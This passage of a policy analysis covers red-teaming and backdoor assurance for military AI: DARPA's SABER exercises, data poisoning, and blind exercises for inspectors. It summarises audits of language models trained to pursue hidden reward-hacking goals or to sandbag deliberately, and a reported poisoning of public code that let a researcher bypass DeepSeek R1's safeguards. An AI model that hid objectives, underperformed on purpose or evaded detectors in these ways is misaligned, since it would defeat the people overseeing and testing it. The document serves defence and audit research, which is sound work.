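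The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, the red team tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, to give a baseline. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

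The red team gets no passwords, weights or ready-made backdoors at the start. However, DARPA plans to vary how much the team knows about the target, from full access to none, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The comparison between those conditions could be one of SABER's most useful results, because it would show how much keeping a model's weights secret protects an army.

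DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part matters, and add up to 1.

Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and an attack slows it to 10, so *P* is 0.5. If *T* is 0.4, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the score is 1/0.425, or about 2.35. An attack that slowed the vehicle to 5 km/h for the same time and cost would score 3.33, 42% higher. DARPA wants scores 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

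The red team could also raise its score by 26% by halving the time and cost, without slowing the vehicle more. Rewarding this is reasonable, since a cheap attack is a more realistic threat than an expensive one. But a commander can't tell from the score alone how much damage was done, and would need to see its three parts separately.

### SABER's money, results and heirs

DARPA told bidders to expect a "limited budget". The total is not public, but the values of three contracts are. Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4.7 million and runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which also lists 51 bids for the competition. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced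 a $4 million contract in May for attacks in the physical world. Together these come to about $12.6 million, excluding the costs of the government team and the groups providing the vehicles.

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025. If the 24 months began with Lockheed's contract instead, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. It isn't publicly known which experiments have taken place. DARPA is not known to have published any results, and it may never publish the most important ones, because much of the work is secret.

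It is also unclear who will keep the team going after January 2028. DARPA's FAQ, dated 31 March 2025, names the Pentagon's operational test office, the Army's simulation and training office, and US Cyber Command as the intended recipients. The test office lost about half its staff soon afterwards. None of the three is publicly known to have agreed to take over the team or pay for it.

A new owner would need test sites and a way to certify red teams, as well as DARPA's toolkit. In March 2025, Bastian told bidders that the Pentagon had no test ground for this kind of red team and no proper guidelines for certifying or using one. DARPA can write down methods and lend its sites for two years, but another office would have to maintain the sites and decide who is qualified.

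### What SABER can show about compromised models

SABER covers data poisoning. In DARPA's example, an attacker breaks into the store of data used to retrain a vehicle's model and alters the data so that the model does badly in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges. DARPA told a bidder that it "will test poisoned data pipelines", but did not guarantee that the vehicle's team would retrain on the altered data.

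Such an experiment could show how hard it is to plant a backdoor in a working military system and whether the defenders notice. That would be valuable because most published experiments assume that the attacker can access the data. But the red team is trying to damage the system, not to check whether a supplier's employee has already sabotaged it. A vehicle could resist every attack in SABER and still contain a backdoor whose trigger the red team never used.

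### What published audits found

Researchers outside the military have run exercises much closer to a search for planted behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the software that grades a model's answers during training. They asked four teams who did not know this to investigate the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden goal. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not find the goal.

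One failure is weak evidence, and the successful teams had both the training data and the weights, so the result doesn't show which helped more. It also comes from a single model that did have a hidden goal, so a team that called every model compromised would have been right.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some honest and some that deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell which were which. Tests of outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

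*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, complicates the case for access to weights. The team built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent inspect them. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs, probably because many of the behaviours can emerge in ordinary conversation if the inspector asks about enough subjects. Such questioning would not reveal a backdoor with an arbitrary three-word trigger.

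A buyer should therefore both ask for the weights and have people question the model at length. Nothing in the three exercises suggests that either can replace the other.

### A blind exercise that tests the inspectors

An agency that relies on inspectors needs to know how often they are right. It could find out by running an exercise in which a planting team alters some models, a referee keeps a list of the altered ones, and inspectors receive all the models under code numbers and decide which to reject. TrojAI used secret test sets to score detection programs in much the same way, but this exercise would score people as they use their tools, work to a deadline and judge which alarms to pursue.

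In a hypothetical exercise, the referee collects 80 vision models of a kind the agency buys. The planting team puts backdoors in 20 of them and fine-tunes the other 60 for just as long on clean data, so that the inspectors can't score well just by flagging every recently changed model. Some of the backdoors work only part of the time, and the team designs a few to evade the inspectors' usual scanner. Nobody tells the inspectors how many models are compromised, since people who expect half will tend to reject about half.

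Three groups of inspectors get the same models and two weeks, but different access:

| Access | Compromised models rejected (of 20) | Clean models rejected (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 2 | 3 |
| Outputs and weights | 14 | 3 |
| Outputs, weights and training data | 17 | 2 |

Inspectors who saw only the outputs rejected 10% of the compromised models and 5% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than guessing. With the weights, they rejected 70% of the compromised models and again 5% of the clean ones. With so few models, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%, and the true false-alarm rate from 1% to 14%. Even so, the agency has a good reason to insist on the weights in its next contract.

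The referee should also record whether the inspectors recovered a working trigger that the supplier could reproduce, and whether they described what it does. If the inspectors find a real flaw that nobody planted, the referee should count it separately, not as a false alarm.

The agency could build a set like this cheaply for small models, or for language models by adapting many copies of one open-weight model. But it would learn little from the results about a frontier model on a supplier's servers, where inspectors may not have access to the weights and the planting team can't practise.

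A different exercise would test the agency's routine for accepting models. The referee slips one compromised model into an ordinary delivery, and only a few officials outside the acceptance office know about it. A hash check should catch a change made after the supplier signed the file, but staff have to find a change made before signing by testing the model. The referee needs a technical block that keeps the model off live networks, and must account for every copy afterwards. Otherwise the exercise could put a compromised model into service.

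Suppliers can test their own safeguards in a similar way. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples in a developer's incoming data to see whether its filters catch them. They also want the government to fund security firms to try to poison frontier models, starting with one or two volunteer companies. The firms would attack copies of the training set-up, because a successful attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars' worth of computing.

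Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to test poisoning of the web text that models first learn from, because later training might remove the effect. They report at least one informal attempt, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and could then bypass the model's safeguards. This shows that an outsider can sometimes succeed, but we don't know from it how often others have tried and failed.

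### Who should do the testing

Few people know both how to break into a protected network and how to poison a model, so Banerjee and Aarne would split the work. Intelligence agency teams would try to get into the computers that hold the data and weights, while specialist firms would attack the model from an assumed level of access. Sinha and colleagues would rather add AI experts to existing cybersecurity red teams, which already have rules of engagement (a written agreement on what the team may attack and when it must stop) and ways to report flaws.

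Others object that AI differs too much from ordinary software and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore this distinction. They are right about whole-system attacks, where the weakness often lies in the connection between a model and the software around it. Cybersecurity experience matters much less for searching a model's weights, and an agency with one open post should probably hire someone who has trained models. SABER's mixed team makes sense for testing a vehicle in the field but would be an expensive way to inspect a classifier.

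People should not judge an exercise that measures their own work. In SABER, the government team helps develop the attacks, carries them out and evaluates the exercises, and DARPA says the effectiveness score mainly measures that team. This is tolerable in a research programme trying to improve its own methods, but a service that used the results to decide whether to accept a weapon would need a separate evaluator. The CDAO has a milder version of the problem. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the medical pilot complemented the office's efforts to speed up the adoption of generative AI. That aim gives the office a reason to prefer findings that are easy to fix.

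### How often, and how secretly

DARPA intends its exercises to be more than one-off checks (*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025), but a nine-month exercise can't precede every update. An agency could attack the whole system before it first enters service and again after a major change to its sensors or training data supply. It could test its inspectors once a year and whenever they start work on a new kind of model. Planted deliveries take so few resources that the agency could make them at random.

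Two services could pay for almost the same red-team exercise on almost the same model. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) points out that each service's test authority now decides for itself which adversarial security tests are necessary, and is not even required to review another's results. He wants these tests to become part of operational testing.

Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results, to avoid giving adversaries a guide, and share anonymised lessons with the participating companies. The details of a working attack need protection, but secrecy can also keep a flaw from the engineers who have to repair it. SABER requires everyone attending its exercises to hold a Secret clearance, and a small firm that fine-tunes models may have no cleared staff. A sensible compromise would be to classify the trigger and the name of the system, give the supplier a version of the results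 that its staff can use, and publish the inspectors' detection and false-alarm rates. An adversary would learn little about any particular system from those rates, and other buyers badly need them.

### Reports without repairs

The obvious objection to red-team exercises is that nobody acts on the reports they produce, and SABER does little to answer it. DARPA says that making the vehicles and drones more robust is outside the programme, although the red team will share what it learns with their developers. There is no public list of repairs made in response to the medical pilot's 800 findings. The Pentagon has also left simpler recommendations from auditors open for years.

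Banerjee and Aarne cite a more hopeful precedent, a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver. An NSA red team used only publicly available tools and exposed serious weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne credit the exercise with starting the work that eventually led to US Cyber Command, which suggests that an alarming demonstration can move an institution that ignores written warnings. But Cyber Command was not established until 2009, 12 years after the exercise, and a compromised model could do a great deal of harm in that time.

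AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues note that a few changed lines of code often fix a software bug, while many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. They recommend adding other defences around the model. If inspectors find a backdoor, the owner can replace the model, retrain it, filter out the trigger or take away the model's access to anything important. Each option means that somebody spends money or loses a useful capability, so a report addressed to everyone will probably go unread.

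Before the exercise starts, the agency should name an official who controls the system's budget and must answer each finding by a set date. It should also decide what happens if that official does nothing. For example, a drone's model could lose permission to suggest targets after 30 days without a response, and regain it only after the red team repeats the attack and fails. The official could still accept the risk, but would have to sign for it, so any decision to field the system would take the known flaw into account.

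Judging a red team by the number of flaws it finds rewards it for reporting trivial ones. A better measure would be how many serious flaws are gone when the team tries again, which means paying the team to come back. If the budget covers attacks on ten systems but no repairs, the agency would do better to attack five and spend the rest on fixing the flaws found.

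## What can an assurance standard certify if no test proves a model clean?

A red team that fixes every flaw it finds may still miss others. Some backdoors have been proved undetectable by any efficient test, so no such test can guarantee finding every flaw in every model. If a standard required suppliers to prove that a model was clean, the only ones to sign would be those willing to claim something they couldn't prove.

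A standard can still certify that the supplier controlled who could change the data and weights, and that the model passed stated tests under stated conditions. It can also certify that the system around the model will limit the damage if the model is compromised. Testers can check this last claim without finding a backdoor, by replacing the model with a version that fails on command and seeing whether the operators notice.

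### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose testers run a model on *n* inputs chosen at random from those it will meet in service, and it never fails. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model never fails in testing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) divided by the number of trials. A clean run of 3,000 trials therefore supports the claim that the model fails less than 0.1% of the time. A single failure in 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 video frames from ten flights over the same valley may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

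None of this applies to a trigger that an adversary chose. Such a trigger might be a painted mark that appears in one ordinary picture in ten million and makes the model fail every time. A random sample of 3,000 pictures has a 99.97% chance of not including the mark, so the model will almost certainly pass. The certificate would be true, since the model does fail on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. But in an attack the adversary could paint the mark on every truck, and the model would fail on all of them. A bigger test hardly helps, because the testers would need about 30 million pictures for a 95% chance of including the mark even once, and the adversary could choose a rarer one.

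The formula becomes useful again once somebody finds a trigger. If a repaired model gives the right answer on 3,000 new pictures that contain the mark, that particular trigger probably now works less than 0.1% of the time.

A few methods give a mathematical guarantee against poisoned data. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025) describes "certified defenses" that split the training data into separate parts and train a model on each. Suppose a developer makes 100 parts and lets the 100 models vote. Each poisoned example falls into one part, so it can corrupt only one vote. If 70 models vote "truck" and 30 vote "car", an attacker has to change 20 votes to force a tie, so 19 poisoned examples cannot change the answer.

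The guarantee is real, but it covers only a small amount of tampering. The 90 mislabelled images in the invented drone example would have exceeded its limit. The developer also has to pay to train 100 models, each on only 1% of the data. The guarantee gives no protection against an insider who edits the finished weights.

### An assurance case for one model

An assurance case sets out such claims so that others can check them. Courtney cites the Pentagon's testers, who define an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of conditions. A model can therefore have a good case for one job and none for another.

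The army in the drone example might claim that, for the next 12 months, it can use the retrained model to help an analyst watch surveillance video for trucks, but not to direct weapons. Its case could look like this (the new figures are also invented):

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drones run the model that the army tested | Any change to the files would change their hashes | Hashes checked at delivery and before each flight | Someone may have altered the weights before the test |
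| Few people could have tampered with the model | The integrator controlled and recorded every change | Signed records, access logs, an outside audit | One of those few people may be disloyal |
| The model finds enough trucks in ordinary conditions | The test pictures resemble what the drones will see | At least 90% found in the army's own pictures | Winter, new camouflage, a different camera |
| A backdoor of a familiar kind is unlikely | The detector usually finds such backdoors and found none here | It caught 51 of 60 planted backdoors | It may miss an unfamiliar kind |
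| A hidden failure would not go unnoticed for long | The analyst sees the raw video, and a radar also reports vehicles | Analysts noticed 46 of 50 staged failures | Parked trucks, tired analysts, bad light |

The last row matters most because it would still hold if the army were wrong about the backdoor. In the staged failures, staff secretly made the model stop reporting trucks, and the analysts noticed 92% of the time. With only 50 trials, the true rate could be as low as about 81%. It could also be lower in a real attack, since an adversary would choose a moment when the analyst struggles too, so the army should stage many of the failures at dusk and at the end of long shifts.

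A reviewer has to judge the reasoning as well as the documents. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assurance for AI ethics, cites a definition of confidence in an assurance case as certainty that the case is properly structured and correct. A reviewer might accept every number in the fourth row and still reject the argument if the integrator had used an unusual training method, because the detector's error rate on such models is unknown.

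The case also has to be updated when the model changes, as *E-LENS* points out. New weights need a fresh scan and accuracy tests, but the results of the staged failures may remain valid as long as the screen, the radar and the analysts' routine stay the same. Evidence about containment is therefore especially useful to a force that wants to install new models every month.

Courtney warns that a Pentagon system could pass its assurance case, including tests on unfamiliar inputs, and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. The department's rules for operational testing are separate from its rules for AI security. The services also have no shared standard for how many trials a claim needs or which statistical methods are acceptable. One service could accept 300 clean trials as proof of reliability, which puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, while another could demand 3,000, which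 lowers the bound to 0.1%.

### Safeguards outside the model

NIST advises designers to treat models as untrusted components and to limit what an attacker could do by controlling a model's outputs. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude from TrojAI that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering while the model runs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring.

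Limiting an agent's permissions is usually the cheapest protection. An agent with a backdoor that steals passwords cannot send them to an outsider if the network blocks every unapproved address. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt the records. For AI that writes software, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests that an agent submit any high-impact change with evidence that the change meets the security rules. A separate program could check the evidence before the change takes effect.

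How well input filtering works depends heavily on the job. An office can restrict a model to documents from approved sources, although one of those documents may still contain an ordinary phrase that acts as a trigger. A drone's operators can't restrict its inputs in this way, because the adversary decides what the trucks look like. Blurring each picture slightly would probably not stop a broad stripe from acting as a trigger.

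A second sensor helps only if the same trick is unlikely to fool both. If paint causes a model to miss a truck, a second camera feeding a copy of that model will miss it too. Even two models trained differently may both miss it if they began as copies of the same compromised model. Radar is a better check because paint hardly affects it, though it may not distinguish a truck from a bus.

Operators can also monitor the comparison between sensors. If radar detects 40 vehicles on a road where the model usually finds most of the vehicles there, and the model finds only five, software can raise an alarm within seconds. Monitoring the model alone is much less effective, because operators may have only minutes to react once the attack begins.

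They also need a fallback. The Pentagon's guidance recommends packaging models so that operators can return to an earlier version, which works well for a faulty update. It may not work for sabotage, because the earlier version could have the same backdoor, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that nobody can roll weights back to a clean state. The safer fallback is a way of working without the model. In the drone example, the analysts would watch the video themselves and cover less ground. They would have to practise this regularly, because if they can't do the job without the model, an adversary could disrupt their work just by making the model look untrustworthy.

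### From office assistant to targeting aid

Demanding all this for every chatbot would be wasteful. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorization act already requires the Pentagon's assessment team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of a model's final use (text in AGORA). Courtney proposes three tiers. Low-risk office tools would get an automated certificate within 72 hours. Tools that support a mission, such as aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's results. Anything involved in targeting or autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case, which the services would judge jointly.

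The requirements for three typical uses might be:

| Use | Harm if the model is compromised | Evidence before use | Limits on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant that summarises public documents | Wrong summaries, wasted time | Signed files, basic accuracy and security tests | No access to secrets, email or purchasing |
| Aid that searches intelligence reports | Leaked secrets, hidden or distorted warnings | The above, plus an audit of the supplier, a red-team exercise and a scan where the weights are available | Read-only access, no outside connections, links to the original reports |
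| Targeting aid | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops | The above, plus access to the weights, staged failures and an independent evaluator | A different kind of sensor, human confirmation from the original images, a practised fallback |

Courtney puts chatbots and document summaries in the lowest tier, which is right only while they stay isolated. A chatbot that can read classified messages and send email could do more damage than many mission tools. The tier should depend on what the system can reach and who acts on its answers, and should be reassessed whenever either changes. Otherwise a model could enter through the 72-hour route as an office assistant, gradually gain new connections, and end up advising on targets.

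The bottom row also creates a conflict with performance, because the best commercial model may be one whose weights the supplier won't release. A commander could reasonably prefer it to a weaker model that inspectors can scan, especially since scanning a very large model may reveal little. The official should then have to justify in writing accepting the model without that evidence, and demand stronger limits on the system to compensate. Without those limits, the top tier would be no different from the middle one.

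### The official who accepts the risk

An assurance case needs a reader who can refuse approval. At the Pentagon that is the authorizing official, who signs a system's authorization to operate. Under the Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide of July 2025 (DoD, 2025), the computers and software hosting a model need an authorization, but the model itself does not. Staff assess the model separately and add their findings to the system's file, including where the model came from, how its developer trained it and the results of scans and tests.

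DoD acknowledges in the guide that there is no "one-size-fits-all" answer to how much evidence is sufficient. This leaves room for judgement, but an official with a deadline has no rule to follow.

The process is also weak when models change. According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization, although staff must assess the model and the official can choose to require reauthorization. A compromised model could therefore be added as a routine update under an authorization signed the year before. Agencies could prevent this by having the official approve each model by its hash, for a stated use, so that no other model file is permitted to run.

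Authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though DoD says that performance should inform their decisions. A backdoor that hides trucks from a model is both a security problem and a performance problem, so the authorizing official and the testers may each assume the other has dealt with it. For a targeting aid, it would make sense for the authorizing official to sign for the security risk and the commander to sign for the operational risk, on the same document.

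The Pentagon tracks a system's unfixed weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", which sets out how each one will be closed. That works for a missing software patch, but no amount of work can rule out an unknown backdoor, so its entry would either stay open forever or be removed without being resolved. An authorization with conditions is a better place to record the doubt. The official granting it could permit the model's use for surveillance and permanently forbid its use in weapons, since the doubt about this model will always remain.

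Officials also need evidence they can understand. TrojAI's testers built a tool called FEUD that takes a recovered trigger, describes it in words and redraws it as a more natural picture. Reese and colleagues report that, in a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. An official could judge the risk from a clear picture of a trigger without training in statistics, but FEUD doesn't yet produce clear pictures reliably.

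In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new approach to cybersecurity risk that puts more emphasis on continuous monitoring. This should help officials respond sooner to visible failures, but it gives no earlier warning of a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### What existing standards say about poisoned models

NIST's taxonomy sets no requirements, but it has the clearest account of the threat. It gives each kind of attack a code and separates poisoned data from direct changes to a model. NIST notes that most defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and that one kind of detector requires training thousands of models. The taxonomy also cites a finding that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. NIST calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open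 problem".

NIST's control overlays are meant to be more practical. NIST publishes a large catalogue of security controls for federal systems, and an overlay adapts some of them to one kind of system. In an outline for AI that makes predictions, NIST (2026) describes 11 sample controls, such as giving each user and program only the permissions it needs, and links them to the attack codes. Several of the codes cover tampering with a model, but none of the sample controls is linked to the codes for backdoors planted through training data. The list is incomplete, and NIST proposes to add controls on provenance and fail-safe procedures, so the finished version may fill this gap.

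NIST planned to publish the first full drafts of its control overlays by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only a concept paper and the outline. (The new name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.) Organisations will be free to adopt as much or as little as they like. The outline also assumes systems of moderate impact, and its examples are predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants, so a targeting aid would need considerably more than the outline covers.

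The Pentagon's guide lists poisoned datasets, compromised commercial products and backdoors among the risks. It applies to every AI system the department operates, but each part of the department chooses how to follow it and how much risk to tolerate. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in service, although the department wants organisations to use it when they update those systems and in their annual reviews.

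Britain does better at naming who is responsible. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI (JSP 936), published in November 2024, makes senior officers answerable for AI in their part of defence and requires higher-level approval for the riskiest projects. It treats security as one part of dependability and sets no pass mark for a backdoor scan. The same month, the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together the intelligence agency GCHQ, defence scientists and universities. The laboratory does research and does not certify models. It could measure detectors' error rates, but a buyer would still have to turn the results into a requirement, the step where TrojAI's work stalled.

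The European standards body ETSI based its AI security standard, published in 2025 as TS 104 223, on a British code of practice. Of all these documents, it comes closest to a usable checklist for the supplier's process. According to the standard, developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so they must record where the data came from and how they used it. They must also publish hashes of the model files they release, and anyone who uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice. An auditor can check all of this, but a supplier could do all of it and still deliver a model with a backdoor. The standard would therefore support the second row of the army's table and very little of the fourth.

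NATO has the most to gain from a common standard, because one ally may base decisions on information from another ally's model. Its members agreed principles for responsible military AI in 2021, and its review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard in 2023. The alliance's 2024 strategy also called for shared testing arrangements. NATO is not publicly known to have issued any standard for checking models for backdoors.

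None of these documents is known to set a maximum for how many backdoors a test may miss or how many clean models it may flag. The test methods ordered by NSPM-11 might do so for the United States.

### What the Pentagon learned from microchips

Buyers of microchips have faced a similar problem for decades. A modern chip can have billions of transistors, and a factory could add a few that disable the chip when they receive a signal. Inspectors can take a sample chip apart layer by layer, but this destroys the chip and does not prove that the next one is clean. The Pentagon therefore began accrediting trusted suppliers in the mid-2000s. It checked their factories, their staff and the custody of each design, and bought its most sensitive custom chips from the suppliers it accredited.

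This gave buyers protection that testing could not, but it limited them to a small group of factories. The most advanced belonged to IBM, which in 2015 transferred its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by Abu Dhabi. The trusted factories also fell well behind the best commercial ones. By 2020 Pentagon officials were arguing for trusting no factory completely and relying more on evidence about the chips themselves.

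For AI, accrediting suppliers should add to the evidence about a model and never replace it. A list of trusted developers would go out of date even faster than a list of trusted factories, because the leading models change every few months. Unlike chips, copies of a model file with the same hash are identical, so a thorough inspection of one covers them all.

### Can a certificate do more harm than good?

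Critics can fairly object that busy people read the word "certified" and skip the conditions. An official might connect a certified model to secret files after refusing to connect an uncertified one. If the certified model is compromised, the certificate has made the attack worse. Certification can also do more to protect the careers of those involved than to protect soldiers, because everyone can say afterwards that they followed the standard.

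A carefully worded certificate helps a little. It could name one file and one use, expire after a year and list the remaining doubts on its first page. Making the safeguards a condition of the certificate gives stronger protection, because connecting the model to a new database would then cancel the certificate automatically.

The certifiers need checking too. A certification body like the one Reese and colleagues recommend could build up reference models and expertise that no single buyer could afford. But if suppliers choose and pay the body, it will be tempted to pass their models. The government could pay instead, test the body on models with planted backdoors as it would its own inspectors, and publish the results.

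Abandoning certificates would not remove false confidence, because officials would still have to accept or reject models. Many would rely on the supplier's reputation or another office's approval, neither of which states what remains uncertain. A narrow certificate is probably better than that for small models that inspectors can examine. But the critics have the better argument when a frontier model runs on the supplier's own servers. A certificate that nobody had tampered with the model would rest almost entirely on the supplier's word, so an assessor should certify only the limits around it.
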